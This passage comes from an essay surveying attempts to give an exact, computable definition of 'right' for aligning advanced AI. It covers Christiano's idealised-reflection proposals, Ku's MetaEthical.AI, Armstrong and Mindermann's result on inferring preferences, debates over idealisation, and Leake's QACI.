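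3. Feed the program the sights and sounds of a place where she can think, with an enormously powerful computer to help her.
4. Let her reflect for as long as she needs, and read off her answer.

She could also create copies of herself to share the work, according to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI. In Christiano's version, her answer is a single number, which the machine then tries to maximise. She could use her computer to simulate the world the machine is acting in and choose the number based on how well things go there.

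We could instead define "right" by asking her for a verdict. We would show her a full description of an act, followed by the question "Is this act right?", and call the act right if and only if she would eventually type "yes". The word "right" then appears in the definition only in quotation marks, as text on her screen. Someone who didn't know what the word meant could still run the program, given enough time, and see what she typed. So the definition is exact and contains no unexplained moral word.

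It is also useless as a decision procedure, since nobody can run the program. But the medical researcher could still estimate its output, just as she could estimate what code all rational people would put forward.

Christiano thought his formalisation was the first exact goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, and that an exact proposal would let critics say precisely what was wrong with it. He did not consider the formalisation an adequate way to control a powerful machine, and said he would not want anyone to run an AI with that goal.

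### Choices about the brain and the room

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every decision about how to model the brain is also an ethical decision. For example, one reason to leave hunger out of the model is that hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but people who have been hungry may feel more for others who suffer.

This objection is stronger against a model that scientists design than against Christiano's. If hunger affected the person's behaviour during the recordings, the simplest program that fits them will probably include hunger. But someone still has to decide whether she gets hungry in the simulated room, how long she stays there, whom she can talk to and, most controversially, whose brain to use. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* concludes that the proposal replaces the question of what is right with questions about which people have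 no useful intuitions, such as how long to run the simulation.

People have also worried that minds are so fragile that a slightly inaccurate model would be useless. Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if a small error leads to bad predictions, the data will soon rule that model out. This works for errors that affect the recordings, but it would not rule out a model whose error makes no difference for a year and a large difference after 300 years.

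The simplest program that fits the data may not even be a model of her brain. *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), an earlier piece by Christiano, considers a universe that follows simple laws from a simple beginning. A short program could simulate that universe, and a few more digits could encode where the recordings are in it. The resulting program would fit the data perfectly and might well be shorter than any description of one brain.

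Such a program would also contain everyone else in the universe. Suppose some of them have vast resources and work out that someone is using the program to define "right". They could make the simulated person behave exactly like the real one until the recordings end, and then say whatever they chose. Other measures of simplicity might deal with some problems of this kind, but apparently not all of them. The example is far-fetched, but it shows how much the definition depends on the word "simplest" in step 2. The recordings don't show how the person would behave in the room, so her answer there depends on which program we choose from those that fit the recordings.

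### Why Christiano changed the approach

Christiano later gave two reasons for abandoning his 2012 definition. First, a machine that was good at acting in the world might still be unable to work out what such an abstract definition implied. Second, the definition relies on hypothetical people who live very differently from anyone real, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least ones we would not share.

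He also changed what the person has to judge. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital, he begins with a formula for the value of a whole possible world:

*U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection*

He then replaces it with a formula for the value of an action:

*U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection*

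Worlds are enormous, and he might have to become a very different person before he could evaluate one, whereas actions are "close to home". The second formula also lets him wait until the reflection to decide how to weigh uncertain consequences. It is more convenient for our purposes because it leads directly to a definition of "right" in the sense of "permissible": an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a higher U′.

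*Superintelligence 21* describes a similar idea of Christiano's, in which a machine called Arthur always takes the action that a man called Hugh would rate most highly if he considered it at length. If they are playing chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, but Hugh may be wrong. We can say so because chess has a standard independent of his ratings. If we define "right" by Hugh's ratings, we can't say that he is wrong about ethics, however badly he reflects. The definition is therefore only as good as the idealised process, and it is hard to say what makes that process good without a moral standard.

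Christiano asks for less in *Implementing our considered judgment*, also on Arbital. He imagines a function that returns the "right" answer to any question, including what a machine should do. He admits that it is far from clear what the right answer is and is willing to settle for a very good one. That is sensible for an engineer, but it gives up on an exact definition.

In 2021 Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, sketched a replacement for the person in the room. It relies on a long chain of people:

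1. A woman today judges what could happen to her over the next 24 hours, and says whom she would trust to make the next judgment. Usually this will be herself, a day older.
2. That person does the same, and so on, many times over.
3. The people in the chain gradually become wiser. Eventually they can answer questions that nobody today understands well enough, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally, and they judge the far future on behalf of the woman who started the chain.

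Everyone in the chain leads an ordinary, or at least realistic, life and judges only what they know well. But small errors can add up. If each handover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the decision to someone whose values had changed in a way the woman would reject, ten years of daily handovers would have about a 31 percent chance of going wrong at least once.

Christiano also acknowledged a difficulty he did not know how to solve. A person late in the chain may realise that something in her past was a mistake. If she says so, the machine may choose a different future in which she never exists, so she has a reason to say that everything is fine.

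The chain is probably a better plan for a machine than the 2012 process, but it is a worse definition of "right". The woman chooses among the people the machine considers possible, so two machines with different beliefs about the future could arrive at different standards.

### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

Christiano's process asks a person what she thinks. June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI instead tries to read her values from the workings of her brain. Ku wrote much of the definition as computer code. It assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level model of what causes what in the world and in every adult human brain, as *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains. These assumptions are meant to turn the philosophical problem into an engineering one. The method has four main steps:

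1. List the possible decision algorithms. Each has beliefs (as probabilities), preferences, and a way of getting from them to choices.
2. Keep the algorithms whose steps correspond to the brain's own causal steps, and choose the one that best compresses the brain's behaviour, meaning that it gives the shortest accurate account of how the brain would respond to every possible input.
3. Work out what values this algorithm would reach if it did better by its own higher-order standards, which are its standards for what to value and how to decide.
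4. Combine the resulting values of different people.

For example, the medical researcher may find that she cares more about patients who resemble her, but think that looks should not influence what she cares about. Ku's method covers many ways her values could develop and gives more weight to those in which she meets her own standards, so a future in which she loses the bias counts for more than one in which she keeps it.

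Developments also count for less if they bring what Ku calls unrelated distortions. A blow to the head might remove the researcher's bias but also her love for her children. A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* asked how anyone could measure how large or unrelated a distortion is. Ku needs a measure that uses no evaluative words, or the definition will contain a hidden "should". Any exact measure would meet that requirement, but different measures would allow different changes of mind, so Ku also needs a reason for choosing one.

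Ku compares the last step to finding a centre of gravity among people's values. Like Oesterheld's formula, this step requires a common scale for different people's values.

The method also takes a position in metaethics, because it assumes that what is right follows from standards people already have. One critic suggested that people's moral views may depend less on their basic standards than on their surroundings, especially on what wins them status. Some groups may reward members for never changing their minds. If those members hold "Never reconsider" as a higher-order standard, Ku's method will extrapolate their present views almost unchanged.

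### The same behaviour, opposite values

To infer a person's values from her behaviour, we have to know how well she acts on them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that we can't infer both from her behaviour alone, even if we know what she would do in every possible situation.

Cephalus always returns what he borrows. Here are four accounts of him:

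| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Returning what he borrows | He does what best serves his values |
| Keeping what he borrows | He does what worst serves his values |
| Nothing | He returns things by reflex |
| People's safety, and fair dealing | He follows a rule that usually serves his values |

All four accounts predict that he will return the weapons to his mad friend, but only the last implies that he is making the kind of mistake Socrates pointed out.

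Write R for a person's values and p for her "planner", which is whatever turns values into behaviour. If π is her behaviour, then p(R) = π. Now define an opposite planner, q, which does with any values what p would do with the reverse of those values, so that q(R) = p(−R). It follows that:

*q(−R) = p(R) = π*

A person with values −R and planner q behaves exactly like a person with values R and planner p. If p is rational, then q is anti-rational, meaning that a person with planner q always chooses the action that is worst by their own values.

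Simplicity gives us little basis for choosing between the two accounts. The second is only slightly longer than the first, because reversing two signs turns one into the other. Which is shorter can also depend on the programming language, as it did with the goals of Light and Stripes.

Simplicity also fails to favour the true account over trivial ones. Suppose the shortest true account of Cephalus's values and his many imperfections as a planner takes 1,500,000 digits. We can work out his behaviour from this account, so describing his behaviour alone takes at most a few more digits, for instructions. Adding "and this is exactly what he wants to do" takes a few more, and gives an account on which he is perfectly rational and never makes a mistake. This account can't be much longer than the true one, and it will often be shorter, because it doesn't have to separate his values from his imperfections.

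Someone who acted on the wrong account could do great harm, as judged by Cephalus's real values. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need extra, "normative" assumptions that observation alone can't supply. For example, we might assume that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake.

This result is the most serious obstacle to recovering an exact standard from people's rules of thumb. If we see only what people do, we can't tell a rule that misfires from one that perfectly expresses an unusual value. The same problem applies to Oesterheld's formula, which identifies goals by assuming that the beings who have them are roughly rational.

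Christiano's process largely avoids having to separate a person's values from her mistakes, because it only has to predict what she would type. But it then treats her final answer as correct, which assumes that she has stopped making mistakes by that point.

### Looking inside the brain

Ku's method uses the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour, which rules out many of the trivial accounts. For example, if Cephalus's brain compares several options before he acts, he isn't acting by reflex.

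Opposite accounts of a person's values can both match the brain step for step. Suppose that a group of neurons fires at a different rate for each option, and that Cephalus always takes the option with the highest rate. We could say that the rate represents how good the option seems and that he chooses the best, or that it represents how bad the option seems and that he chooses the worst. Nothing in the neurons is labelled "good", and Armstrong has argued that full access to someone's inner workings would not reveal her values unless we also had some way to label the parts.

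*25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* adds to the method what philosophers call a principle of charity, which means interpreting people as sensible where possible. Ku's algorithm has to maximise charity as well as match the brain and compress its behaviour. This deals with the anti-rational account, and it is a reasonable assumption because nobody seriously believes that people always do what they most want to avoid.

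Interpreting people charitably is less help with ordinary mistakes, because it leads us to see them as choices. A charitable interpreter might decide that Cephalus cares more about repaying debts than about safety. Evidence from his brain could count against this. If he feels alarm when he sees his friend with the weapons, and the alarm makes him less likely to return things in similar cases, he was probably following a shortcut. This assumes that the alarm reveals what he values and the original habit does not, but most people make that assumption about one another every day. So inspecting the brain probably can separate many mistakes from values, provided that people agree on a few assumptions about how to interpret it. The scans in earlier studies of moral judgment are far too coarse for this, since each point in a typical image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

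### Which idealisation counts

Even if we knew a person's values perfectly, we would still have to choose how to improve on them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents Yudkowsky's proposals, which include asking what she would decide if she knew more, considered more arguments (without their "hacking" her brain), or had more self-control. The result could depend on which of these changes she goes through and in what order.

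Armstrong later studied how to extend a concept to situations where the old assumptions no longer hold. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, includes the example of "mass", which physicists had to extend when they learned about special relativity. They could have used the word for a quantity that is the same at every speed or for one that increases with speed. For an object that weighs a kilogram at rest and moves at 60 percent of the speed of light, the first quantity is 1 kilogram and the second is 1.25. The two are almost identical at everyday speeds, so earlier usage didn't determine which to choose. Most physicists now use the first because it is more convenient. People who extended "right" to the far future might face the same kind of choice, and it would matter more to them.

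Richard Ngo, who thinks no simple and exact theory will fit our moral intuitions, also doubts that idealised reflection would lead to one result regardless of morally arbitrary details. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed this objection at length. He discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, and finds that it can't supply a privileged standard unless strong factual assumptions are true, such as that different idealisations would agree. He thinks the view is mostly left with the more ordinary claims that a person can be mistaken about how to get what she already values, and that she can decide how much authority to give to the conclusions of various hypothetical selves.

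Carlsmith adds that a person can't spend forever trying to approximate the self she would become, because at some point she has to create that self. The same is true of the woman in Christiano's room. Learning that an act is right if and only if she will say it is doesn't help her decide what to say. She has to rely on other reasons, such as who would suffer, and if those don't settle the question, she has to choose.

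One reply is that the details won't matter if she reflects for long enough. Christiano intended her to reflect until her views settled. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the hope that she would reach the same views regardless to a bright beacon that travellers can see from every hilltop, so they all eventually reach it wherever they started. But her views could also settle somewhere else, if every small change to them seemed to her a change for the worse. In experiments, the order of two cases changes philosophers' verdicts. Centuries of thought might remove such effects, so the experiments don't refute the hope, but they don't support it either.

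The philosopher Alex Horne accepts that idealisation produces too many ideal selves. After considering one solution modelled on democracy and another on trusteeship, he concludes that a person's actual self is free to choose which ideal self has authority over her. He thinks this is a tidier version of how some reflective people already deliberate. It gives a person a definite standard once she has chosen. But the medical researcher could choose an ideal self who loves research or one who could never leave a sick man untreated, and both choices would be equally good. Someone who wanted to know what she ought to do, and not only what she is willing to be guided by, would still not have an answer.

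Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have failed to notice that idealisation can serve different purposes in a theory. He thinks the basic idea of subjectivism, that what is good for a person depends on her attitudes, itself requires us to idealise those attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, the theory, rather than our preferences among the results, would determine how to idealise. But his argument is about what is good for a person, and a definition of "right" also has to deal with conflicts between people.

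We could also call an act right only if every reasonable idealisation approves of it, and wrong only if every one condemns it. Most people would presumably still conclude that torturing someone for fun is wrong, whether they reflected for ten years or a thousand. The definition would settle many familiar cases but leave others open, probably including the researcher's choice. It would also require a list of the reasonable idealisations.

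### What scientists would have to supply

Christiano's definition needs enough data about one brain to single it out, while Ku's needs a complete causal model of every adult's brain. There are roughly six billion adults with 86 billion neurons each, so these models would have to cover about 5 × 10²⁰ neurons and all their connections.

In 2024 researchers published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. In 2025 others published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Even a complete map of connections isn't a working model. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, but decades later they still could not reproduce everything the worm does. To predict what someone would think after centuries of reflection,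 researchers would also need to know how her connections change as she learns.

This gives people who want to build safe machines a reason to look for another approach. One contributor to the online discussion *Formalize the meaning of “a value system for a physicalist agent”* thought it far too risky to delay progress on values until we have whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of an entire brain.

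Tamsin Leake's proposal QACI, from 2022 and 2023, replaces the brain data with two computer files. A real person receives a file containing a question, works on it for perhaps a week, and saves her answer in a second file. The definition is based on what the second file would have contained if the first had been different. Her answer can include a new question for another imaginary week, so the reflection can continue for as long as she likes. Nobody has to scan her brain, but the two files have to be located using mathematical models of the whole universe, with more weight given to simpler models. The definition therefore again has to exclude models whose inhabitants could tamper with the answer.
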